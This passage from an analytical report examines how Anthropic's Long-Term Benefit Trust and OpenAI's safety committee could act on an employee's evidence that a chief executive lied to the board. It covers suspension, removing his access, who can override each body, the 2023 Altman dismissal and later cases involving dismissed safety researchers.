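Directors who are not ready to dismiss the chief executive might agree to suspend him during an investigation, remove his access to some of the company's systems, or let him keep working under supervision. These measures need as many votes as dismissal, but the votes should be easier to get. In the three-to-three split, the last director might want to hear the chief executive's explanation before ending his career, but still agree that he should not control the evidence in the meantime.

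Neither the Trust nor the Committee is known to have the power to order any of this on its own. The trustees could urge Hastings to call a meeting. The Committee might present a restriction on access as a safety measure, and this would be easier to defend if the restriction applied to every executive.

Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, so a special committee that excludes the chief executive could suspend him if its terms allowed that. The full board would first have to vote to create the committee, and that vote could also tie. Anthropic's Safety and Risk Committee already exists, but it would need clear authority over executives before it could suspend one.

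#### Cutting off access

Taking away the chief executive's access is the measure that best fits the engineer's evidence. It would stop him from opening more accounts or deleting messages while the directors investigated, and they could easily restore his access if he turned out to be innocent.

Once an outside firm had copied the logs, the directors would tell the head of security in writing to disable the chief executive's accounts and to take instructions from a named director until further notice. They would tell the chief executive at almost the same time, because he could use advance notice to remove evidence. They would not tell the security team in advance either, because someone might warn him.

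Disabling one login might not cut off an executive's access, because he may also have administrator rights, passwords shared with assistants, or AI agents that keep working under his name. The investors' accounts would also stay open unless someone closed them separately. The chief executive could still phone a loyal employee and ask for a favour, so the staff who control access would need to know that his instructions no longer counted.

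The head of security would be in a difficult position because he or she works for the person whose access the directors want to remove. A signed board resolution would help a great deal, but a message from one trustee or from Kolter would not.

#### Suspension

Suspension goes further, because it also removes the chief executive's authority over staff. The colleague who opened the accounts could talk to investigators more easily if the chief executive no longer decided promotions and pay. The board would have to name a temporary replacement. At Anthropic the obvious choice is the president, Daniela Amodei, but she could hardly supervise an inquiry into her brother, so the directors would do better to choose another senior manager or one of themselves.

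A suspension would be hard to keep secret. As a listed company, Anthropic generally has four business days to tell investors when its chief executive leaves or hands his duties to someone else, even temporarily. The share price would probably fall, and employees would guess at who had complained. Those consequences alone might make directors hesitate. They could limit the damage by paying him as usual, setting a date for the investigators to report, and stating that they had reached no conclusion.

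His contract could make a long suspension as expensive as a dismissal, because many executives can resign and collect severance if the company greatly reduces their duties. Rijo lists severance and director pay among the contracts that Anthropic filed for its listing, so directors there would at least know the likely cost before they acted.

#### Supervised duties

Supervision is the easiest measure to agree on, but also the easiest to evade. The board might require a second person to approve anything the chief executive did with an unreleased model, and have someone else check his statements to directors against the records. He could still meet customers and run the rest of the business. Supervision might be enough if the investigation found that he had been careless about access but had honestly believed what he told the board.

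Supervision would be a poor response to a deliberate lie, because it depends on the executive reporting what he does, and the engineer's complaint is that he hid what he did. The second person would probably be one of his subordinates, who might not want to refuse him. If the message about leaving the investors' names off the list is genuine, suspending him would be much safer.

For any of these measures to work, a majority of directors has to meet before the chief executive hears about the report. Both companies could make this easier by adopting a rule in advance, such as one that lets the lead independent director freeze any executive's access for 72 hours and requires the board to meet before the freeze ends. The freeze would be too short to use for taking over the company, but it would give the board a chance to act on the engineer's report while the logs were still intact.

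## Who can overrule, change or abolish these bodies

Suppose the directors believe the engineer and dismiss the chief executive. If his allies can replace those directors a month later, he may get his job back, and by then he will probably have worked out who copied the logs. An oversight body's power gives the engineer little protection if the accused or his allies can cancel it. Overseers may also be less willing to act if they know they could lose their positions for it.

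Conrad Black tried to abolish a board committee at Hollinger International, a newspaper company he controlled through a holding company. He stepped down as chief executive in 2003 after an internal investigation into payments that the board had not properly approved. Other directors then formed the committee, which could interfere with his plan to sell the holding company. Black had the holding company use its votes to rewrite the newspaper company's bylaws, which abolished the committee and required unanimous votes for important board decisions. In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the new bylaws because he had adopted them for an improper purpose. Courts can reverse this kind of move, but somebody has to sue and wait for a judgment.

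### How stockholders could change the Trust in 2023

Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so this route should now be closed. A supermajority of stockholders (well above half) could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

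The lawyers called this last route a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. They wrote that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience with the Trust and developed more powerful technology. But they did not give any percentages, so the provision was almost impossible to assess. A 60% requirement might have let a few large investors take control of the Trust within days, whereas a 90% requirement would have let almost any sizeable group of stockholders block a change.

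The lawyers also mentioned that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough, had a separate right to enforce the trust agreement. The founders of a purpose trust have to name someone who can go to court if the trustees neglect its aim, because nobody benefits personally from the trust. The minimum holding period may have been meant to stop investors from buying shares just to attack the trustees.

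An accused chief executive could still misuse this right by having the company's lawyers claim that the trustees had abandoned the Trust's purpose by trying to remove him. The board could tell the lawyers to stop, but the trustees would have to spend time defending themselves when they should be examining the engineer's evidence.

### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that, on the public evidence, the Trust might lose its powers if it did anything stockholders disliked. Amazon and Google might own enough shares to supply much of the supermajority. Even without a vote, the threat of one could make the trustees cautious. The post also treated Anthropic's silence about the percentages as evidence, since publishing them would do the company little harm unless they made the Trust look weak.

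Anthropic's staff said little in reply. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told the post's author that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. Another participant in the discussion had often asked Anthropic employees to clarify the company's commitments, and they had always answered that they could not and referred the participant to its official publications.

Other readers made more substantial objections. One would call the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for example with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. This reader pointed out that nobody considers the US president powerless just because Congress can override a veto. Another replied that a president is powerless to veto a bill if a disciplined supermajority supports it, and compared the Trust to the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in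 2023.

Both sides have a point, but the more pessimistic one fits the engineer's case better. The Trust could be useful in many ordinary disagreements, when stockholders are divided or not paying attention. But stockholders are most likely to unite against the trustees when a popular chief executive is fighting for his job.

The argument from Anthropic's secrecy about the terms was weaker, because an outsider could not have learnt much from that secrecy either way. One commenter suggested that the terms might be strong and that Anthropic kept them private to avoid reminding investors of the chaos at OpenAI. Another replied that its major investors presumably knew the terms already.

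Anthropic's later disclosures answered several of these questions.

| Question in 2024 | Position after the listing |
|---|---|
| Will the Trust really get a majority of the board? | Yes, it has the right to fill four of seven seats |
| Can stockholders cancel its powers through the company's charter? | loops found no such provision in the charter that applied in early October 2026 |
| Could Amazon and Google supply the votes? | Probably not, because their shares carry no general vote |
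| Is the trust agreement public? | Yes, since 26 October 2026 |
| Can anyone still overrule the trustees? | Yes, the founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

The charter that loops examined allowed the Trust's Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several other classes. Delaware law also requires directors to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The Trust elects most of the directors and holds the only Class T share, so its opponents would struggle to pass an amendment without its support.

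However, the trustees cast the Trust's vote under the trust agreement, so anyone who could rewrite that agreement or replace the trustees could obtain the Trust's consent without amending the charter. Similarly, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

Amazon and Google are now less of a threat to the trust than they seemed in 2024. Zinner puts their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, but both hold Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires it. In 2023, the right to enforce the trust agreement depended on how much equity a stockholder owned, not on votes. If that wording survived, the two companies might still be able to take the trustees to court, which could give them some influence over the trustees.

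### Whether the trust agreement is still secret

On 7 October 2026, loops complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and argued that the public has an interest in knowing who controls a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity. The complaint also covered a "Voting Agreement" that the charter mentions and that the Trust appeared to have signed. Such an agreement could in theory oblige the trustees to choose directors in a particular way.

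Anthropic met the main demand less than three weeks later, when it filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement before going public. It is less clear what happened to the Voting Agreement. The exhibits that Rijo lists include a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but readers can't tell from the titles whether either replaced it. Private companies often end their voting agreements when they go public.

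The listing should also make it harder to change the Trust quietly. A listed company has to report amendments to its charter or bylaws within days. A change to the trust agreement that shifted control of the board would probably be important enough to disclose too, although investors might hear about it only afterward.

### The founder share

Outside investors were the main worry in 2024, but the founder share now gives most of the general vote to the seven co-founders, who hold that share through a company they jointly own. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the founder share. Lichtenberg calculates that each co-founder could give away 98% of their own shares and keep a say in how the founder share's votes are cast.

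A majority of the co-founders has to agree on how to use it. If each has one vote, an accused Dario Amodei would need support from three others, one of whom might be his sister. Stockholders may usually vote in their own interest, so Delaware law generally wouldn't require him to step aside from this decision, although he should step aside from a board vote on his own dismissal. A controlling stockholder does have some duties, such as not deliberately harming the company.

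If the co-founders cannot reach a majority, the founder share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A shares, so a disagreement among the founders would leave the decision to the other stockholders. For example, if 70% of the Class A votes opposed the chief executive's candidate for the board, the founder share would also split 70 to 30, and the candidate would lose by the same margin overall. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would still have some votes, because each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Rijo reports that two charities have irrevocably given Amodei the right to vote their shares.

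The holders of the founder share cannot remove the directors whom the Trust elects, but they might be able to change the bylaws to make it harder for those directors to act. If they passed a bylaw requiring five of seven votes to dismiss a chief executive, the Trust's four directors could no longer dismiss one on their own. Many listed companies make it difficult for stockholders to change the bylaws, and Anthropic's charter may do so too. A court might also strike down a bylaw that the founders adopted during an investigation, as one did in Black's case.

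By default, stockholders need at least ten days' notice of a meeting, while directors can sometimes meet within hours. The Trust's directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive before his allies could organise a stockholder vote. Preventing his return would be harder if those allies later gained control of the board.

The founders lose this control once their company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. If all seven are members today, five would have to leave before the 90 days could begin. Dismissing the chief executive might not remove him from the founders' company, because membership is separate from his job. The founders' agreement should settle whether he could stay and keep voting. The Trust's right to elect directors does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

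### What the employees can do

Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, and told investors that it pays nothing and carries a vote only on certain limited matters. Overruling the Trust appears to be one of them, since by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can do so together. Stokel-Walker found that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

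The founders cannot hold Class E stock, so they cannot carry out an override alone if it needs Class E votes. This is better for the engineer than a rule that let the chief executive's closest colleagues decide everything. The chief executive would need the employees' help, and some of them would want to know why the trustees had turned against him.

How much protection this gives depends on how many employees have to agree. Anthropic changed its share structure after Morley and colleagues described the rules, so that figure should come from the final charter and the trust agreement. A chief executive whom most employees admire could easily win a bare majority, but a minority of worried employees could stop him if the requirement is much higher.

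Employees may be well placed to judge whether the trustees have lost touch with the company, because they know more about its work than most investors do and many joined for its stated mission. But they also work for the executives, and often own shares that would lose value in a public fight. In 2023, OpenAI's staff revolted in support of their chief executive before they knew what the directors had against him. The engineer's colleagues might do the same if the trustees kept the logs confidential.

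The engineer would presumably have Class E votes too. According to Rijo, Anthropic takes the stock away from anyone who joins a competitor. An employee who reported the chief executive and then left for OpenAI would therefore lose any vote on whether the trustees kept their powers.

### Why someone should be able to overrule the trustees

If three trustees believed a forged message and had an honest chief executive dismissed, employees and investors would suffer most of the damage. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on so few people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

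Trustees might also stop doing their job, use the Trust for a cause of their own, or fall under the influence of a competitor or a government. Without an override, the company would have to hope that a court could fix the problem. Even the 2024 post that called the Trust possibly powerless accepted that other groups might need some power over it, and objected mainly to the secrecy. The override may also have helped make the Trust possible, since investors would be less willing to finance a company whose trustees nobody could overrule.

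The case against the override is that it gives the most power to the people with the strongest reasons to misuse it. The founders have worked together for years, and one of them could be the accused. They could avoid defending a lie to the board by telling employees that four outsiders with little experience of AI were about to wreck the company, and many would find that persuasive.

Some way to override these bodies seems necessary, but who can use it matters as much as how many votes it takes. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested requiring agreement from many independent people and giving large stockholders less than proportional weight. Under a square-root formula, for example, someone with 100 times as many shares would get only ten times as many votes. The commenter recognised that large investors could evade this by dividing their shares among shell companies.

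When a founder is accused, Anthropic could use a simpler rule that suspends the override until an independent investigation has finished, with a time limit of perhaps 90 days. The accused founder would have no vote on whether to use the override afterwards. Employees and investors could still correct the trustees, but they would have the investigators' findings when they did.

### What stops OpenAI from abolishing the Committee

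OpenAI's Committee has no stock and no separate legal existence. A majority vote of the Foundation's board can normally reverse the decision that created it. The board could also agree with Group, whose directors are nearly the same people, to change the contract that supports the Committee's powers.

Within OpenAI, the Committee's best protection against abolition may be its members' own votes on the Foundation board. In the earlier example of a ten-member board, a motion to abolish the Committee would tie, and so fail, if all five Committee members voted against it. But the other five directors would only need to persuade one of them or wait for one to leave.

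The October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware also protect the Committee. If the Foundation's directors abolished it or took away its power to halt releases, they would be breaking a promise to the state as well as reversing their own decision.

The attorneys general also supervise charities. They can investigate whether a nonprofit is following its purpose, and ask a court to intervene if its directors have betrayed that purpose. Members of the public usually cannot bring such a case. The engineer could tell either office that OpenAI was dismantling the Committee, but could not force the state to sue. Kolter or Christiano might be able to go to court as directors of the Foundation, depending on which state's law applied.

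This protection lasts only as long as the promises in the California memorandum. Anyone relying on the memorandum should check whether those promises expire and how much notice OpenAI must give before changing the Committee. A requirement to notify the state after a change would be much less useful than one that gave officials time to object.

The states could also agree to relax the conditions. OpenAI might ask them to if the present structure made it harder to sell shares to the public. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that this would not be surprising, and that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". There is no public sign that OpenAI has made such a request. The interviewee accepted that the Foundation still had a veto on safety and security, but doubted that it would make much difference.

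Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, was more positive about the agreements. She told Stokel-Walker that they offered stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. But she worried that directors who sit on both boards would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

### State officials compared with a charter

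An agreement with a state and a company's charter protect an overseer against different people.

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | The charter and the trust agreement | Agreements with two attorneys general |
| Who can remove that protection | The founders and employees together, or the trustees and stockholders by agreement | OpenAI, if the attorneys general consent |
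| Does the accused have a vote? | Yes, through the founders' company | Not on whether the states consent, though Altman votes on the Foundation's board |
| Who can go to court to defend the body | The Trust itself, as a stockholder | The attorneys general, and possibly Foundation directors |

OpenAI's arrangement probably protects better against a sudden attempt to abolish the overseer during an investigation. Even if Altman won over all the staff and investors, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still refuse to release OpenAI from its promises. They do not work for him or own the founders' votes. But both are elected, and a successor might care less about a predecessor's agreement or have more urgent cases.

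Anthropic's arrangement is better when the damage is slower or less visible. If the company refused to recognise a director the Trust had elected, the trustees could go to court without first persuading a state official to act. OpenAI's Committee could lose much of its influence without any breach that an attorney general would notice. For example, the Foundation's board could replace Seligman with someone who rarely asked questions, or OpenAI's managers could send the Committee information a few days too late.

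## What happened when these arrangements were tested

In November 2023, senior employees told OpenAI's directors that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was misleading people, and the directors dismissed him. This did not test the Committee, which did not exist yet, but it is the closest real case to the engineer's. It began well for the employees because they reached directors who believed them and had the votes to act, but Altman was back in the job four days later.

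### How the complaints about Altman reached the board

Three of the six members of OpenAI's board then worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

In a deposition (sworn questioning outside court) for *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors then asked him to put his concerns in writing. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had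 wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

Most of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati testified in the lawsuit that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She said she checked with the company's top lawyer, found that his account did not match Altman's, and had the model reviewed.

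The directors had their own reasons to doubt what they heard about safety reviews. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that Altman once told them the safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one. Another time, an employee stopped a director after a long board meeting and asked whether the board knew that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman had not mentioned the test in the meeting.

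These two incidents are more like the engineer's case than the memo's general accusations are, because a director could check what Altman had said, or left out, against a record. In the second, an employee got important information to a director by meeting one in a corridor, which worked that time but is hardly a reliable system.

### The secret vote and Altman's return

Sutskever sent his memo to the three independent directors in a self-deleting email because he worried it would leak. He testified that he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The four directors also kept Brockman out of the discussions. They told Murati the evening before they acted because they wanted her to run the company temporarily. They told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only minutes before the public announcement.

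| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismiss Altman and remove him from the board. They also remove Brockman as chair, and he resigns from the company. |
| Saturday 18 | Executives and investors press the directors to bring Altman back. |
| Sunday 19 | Talks fail, and the directors replace Murati with Emmett Shear, an outside technology executive. |
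| Monday 20 | Microsoft offers to hire Altman and Brockman. Employees publish a letter demanding their return. |
| Tuesday 21 | The directors agree to reinstate Altman. |

The letter had about 500 signatures when it first appeared, and soon more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied most of the complaint, both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

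Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor became chair. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Altman has accepted some of the blame, but not that he is dishonest. In January 2025 he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He had earlier apologised for how he treated a director he believed was harming the company, evidently Toner. The two had argued over a research paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. He testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Some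 of the incidents may also have innocent explanations. For example, the head of a fast-growing company could honestly misremember which of three features had passed a review.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors had weaker evidence than a 52-page memo suggests. Sutskever testified that he had fully believed what Murati told him and had not checked some of it. For example, Murati passed on another executive's claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, and Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He said he had since learnt how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

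The directors could have hired outside lawyers to interview the executives before the vote. But each interview would have made Altman more likely to hear about the inquiry, and they thought he could stop it if he did. Anyone investigating a chief executive has to weigh what interviews could reveal against the risk that the chief executive hears about them. The engineer's evidence would make that choice easier, because someone could copy the logs and the chief executive's message without interviewing anyone.

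An allegation of one documented lie is also easier to defend than a general complaint about someone's character. Murati might have seen a pattern of deception where another executive saw a manager who often changed his mind, and both could have been sincere. It is harder to disagree about whether the investors' accounts existed on the day the chief executive denied it. But a single lie is easier to excuse as a mistake, so the engineer's evidence might persuade directors that the chief executive lied without persuading them to dismiss him.

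The directors then failed to explain their decision. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. In their letter, employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence despite many requests.

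Part of the reason was that the directors were trying to protect a source. According to Hagey, Murati was among the executives who demanded an explanation from them. They did not feel able to reveal that she had given them much of the evidence. They may also have worried that publicly accusing someone of lying could lead to an expensive defamation suit.

A board that received the engineer's report could avoid some of this difficulty by having its own investigators obtain the same records. It could then tell staff that it had found two secret accounts and a false statement to directors, without mentioning a whistleblower. Colleagues might still guess who had complained, but the board's explanation would not depend on that person's word.

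Finally, the directors had little leverage. They kept their legal authority throughout, and nobody outvoted them. But they could not run OpenAI if nearly everyone left, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI depended on. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his departure put at risk an upcoming sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

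The directors seem not to have prepared for this. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Over that weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, a competitor whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the merger did not happen. That they considered this suggests they had no settled plan for running the company without Altman.

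Better evidence and a better explanation might not have been enough to keep the staff. An employee who stood to make millions from the share sale might have wanted Altman back regardless of what he had told the board. Murati and Sutskever already knew most of the evidence and still signed the letter, so the fear that the company would collapse evidently mattered a great deal. More evidence would have done little to calm that fear. The directors would probably also have needed a successor whom employees respected, an assurance that the share sale would go ahead, and Microsoft's agreement not to hire everyone.

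### The Committee's record on delaying models

When O'Brien asked Zico Kolter in November 2025 whether the Committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. In his later testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, he said the Committee had formally requested a delay twice, so it was more active on models than outsiders could tell in 2025.

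The two formal requests are good evidence that OpenAI's managers will wait when the Committee is dissatisfied with a model. They are weaker evidence of how managers would respond to a complaint against one of them, because someone who accepts a two-week delay to a product can still fight hard to keep their own job.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the Committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Calvin had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had served him with a subpoena at his home while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. But he added that the company's commitments could "just be the words on paper", and that nobody knew yet. Kolter's later testimony makes that outcome less likely for decisions about models.

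Before October 2026, there was no public sign that the Committee had received an employee complaint about Altman or anyone else. OpenAI's compliance staff may pass safety concerns to it, but the company has not published how often they do.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to the Committee after OpenAI dismissed them. All three had worked on the safety of the company's models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported their dismissal on 1 October, and OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

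A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Committee, the company's Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also posted a short account on social media.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason for the dismissal, in the researcher's account | Defence |
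|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She had access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
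| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor | He believes all three put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |

OpenAI gave a very different account, writing that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no more specific reasons.

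Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what both sides have published. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot release without exposing confidential work or other employees. The researchers may have followed everyday practice while breaking a written rule, since they describe policies that were changing during the investigation. But Korbak said OpenAI gave him his reason only verbally. The three also complained that they had no chance to answer a rumour about a memo for the board, because nobody had raised it with them.

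This is not known to be a case of reprisal for a complaint about Altman. In their letter, the researchers did not accuse him of misconduct. They urged the company to keep his 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Korbak said the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him.

The case still matters to the engineer, who has copied access logs and a message from the chief executive, both of which could count as sensitive information. If the engineer showed either to the wrong person, OpenAI could dismiss them and truthfully say they had broken its policy. A careful employee would therefore get legal advice before copying anything more. They might also tell an investigator where the records are instead of sending copies, although records left in place are easier for someone else to delete.

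Korbak and colleagues believed that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right about all three. Employees who don't know exactly what the dismissed staff did wrong can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help with this problem.

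They ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan employees had used in 2023 to demand Altman's return. Staff can evidently organise around safety too. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition on pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees had signed. But supporting a general policy is much safer than supporting a colleague who has accused the chief executive of lying.

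### Whether the Committee responded to the letter

The researchers approached the Committee only after they had lost their jobs. In their letter, they asked it and the other two bodies to keep the company's promises to outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They did not ask the Committee to reinstate them or investigate a particular executive, so it would be unfair to count the letter as a request for an inquiry that the Committee refused.

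OpenAI publicly answered the researchers the day after they published the letter. The Committee is not known to have answered, publicly or privately. Its members might have questioned managers that week and decided that the dismissals were justified, or they might have considered the dismissals a personnel matter outside their remit.

The Committee had a good reason to ask questions. OpenAI has said the Committee will oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak and Balesni had both worked on that investigation. An overseer would normally want to know whether removing two people from an investigation changes what the investigators can find. The Committee could ask this without deciding whether OpenAI had treated the researchers fairly.

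According to the letter, Balesni had also discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives before his dismissal, and understood that senior people at the company supported it. He could therefore reach directors, at least about a project that his managers knew about. He was still dismissed, though it isn't public whether any director knew about the dismissal in advance.

### The Trust's record of appointing people

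Most of the Trust's public actions have been appointments. It gained three trustees in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment on 21 January, and Bernanke and Stubbs followed in July and October. Cuéllar left for his job at the company after about seven months. Stubbs may be the best suited of the three to handle a complaint that nobody wants to believe. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Daniela Amodei told Kahn that he had followed evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Following unpopular evidence about a person is a different skill, but he has at least done something similar.

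The Trust has been slow to choose directors, its main way of influencing the company. If the 2024 press account of its schedule was right, it could fill a second board seat from July 2024 and a third from that November. Jay Kreps took the first seat in May 2024, but Reed Hastings did not take the second until May 2025. The third stayed empty until Chris Liddell joined in February 2026.

Vas Narasimhan's appointment that April finally gave the Trust's directors four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned in May, so their majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops urged the Trust to fill it.

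The Trust had one fewer director than it was entitled to during the months when Anthropic was preparing for its stock market listing and making some of the most important decisions about who would control it. The company's plans included a founder share with 50.1% of the general vote. The trustees may have had sensible reasons for taking so long. A director of Anthropic needs relevant experience and no serious conflict of interest, and candidates may also have wanted to see the terms of the listing before they joined.

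There is no public case in which the Trust removed a director, opposed the chief executive or asked for an outside review of a risk report. Trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, as Kahn notes, so they may have changed some of those decisions privately. They could also have told Anthropic they would oppose a plan, leading it to drop the plan before anyone outside heard of it.

Anthropic has given the trustees a regular place to comment in public. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress and ends with a commentary from the Trust. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that the company would publish such a report every year and owed the public "an honest accounting". Trustees who had lost confidence in the company's leaders could say so in the commentary. They would probably not mention a complaint they were still investigating, because that would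 warn the accused. The company publishes the report, so they might need another way to reach the public during a serious dispute.

### How many internal reports the companies have disclosed

Neither company is known to publish regular figures on how many employees use its reporting channels or what happens to their reports. In December 2025, AIWI described two levels of openness about whistleblowing. The first is publishing the whistleblowing policy, which OpenAI and Anthropic had done and four other major AI companies had not. The second is also publishing how employees use the system and with what results, which no AI company had done.

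Anthropic had come closest. AIWI noted that the company had informally shared some information on use of the channel during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR. But AIWI still hoped for regular public figures, and a single disclosure does not show whether reports are becoming more common or whether staff trust the channel more.

AIWI suggests that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people who report suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. If a company's reports fell from 40 one year to 10 the next, its managers might be behaving better, or employees might have stopped believing that reporting is worth the risk. A rise in the share of anonymous reports would support the second explanation.

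For the engineer, the most useful figures would be how many reports named a senior executive and how many of those reached a director who did not work for the company. A total that mixed complaints about the chief executive with complaints about missed safety training would not help much. But if a company disclosed that it had received only one complaint against an executive in a given year, it might expose the person who made it. The company could reduce that risk by publishing a combined figure for several years, or by letting an outside auditor confirm that every such report had reached the right directors.

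### What the absence of known cases can show

No employee is publicly known to have taken a complaint about a chief executive to the Committee or the Trust. There may have been no complaints, or employees may have gone to a lawyer, a regulator or an ordinary director instead. Members of one of the two bodies may also have received a complaint and dealt with it well, ignored it, or accepted a false explanation.

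To outsiders, a report that was handled well could look the same as one that was never read. Suppose Kolter received the engineer's logs, Nicole Seligman obtained the rest of the records, and the directors confronted the chief executive. He might admit what he had done, close the accounts and accept a rule that two people must approve outside access. The directors would have no obvious reason to announce this, and the engineer might prefer that they didn't.

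The absence of publicly known complaints is reasonable evidence against a large number of confidential ones, but weak evidence against one or two. Suppose, for illustration, that each confidential complaint has a 20% chance of becoming public. If there had been three complaints, the chance that none became public would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With ten complaints, it would be about 11%. The true chance of a complaint becoming public could be much lower than 20%, because the people involved have strong reasons to keep quiet.

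The lack of public reports is better evidence about drastic action than about quieter measures. Neither company could easily hide the dismissal of its chief executive, because employees and investors would notice within hours, so it is safe to conclude that neither body has brought one about. Quieter measures, such as a warning or the loss of access to one system, could have happened without anyone outside knowing.

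The history of these companies is also a reason not to assume that something didn't happen because it hasn't become public. The public learnt many details of Sutskever's memo from his deposition, almost two years after he wrote it, and Kolter discussed the Committee's delays under oath after declining to discuss them with a journalist. Both disclosures came from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees have not had to answer similar questions in a public trial, so outsiders know less about how they behave in private, which may partly explain the Trust's quieter record.
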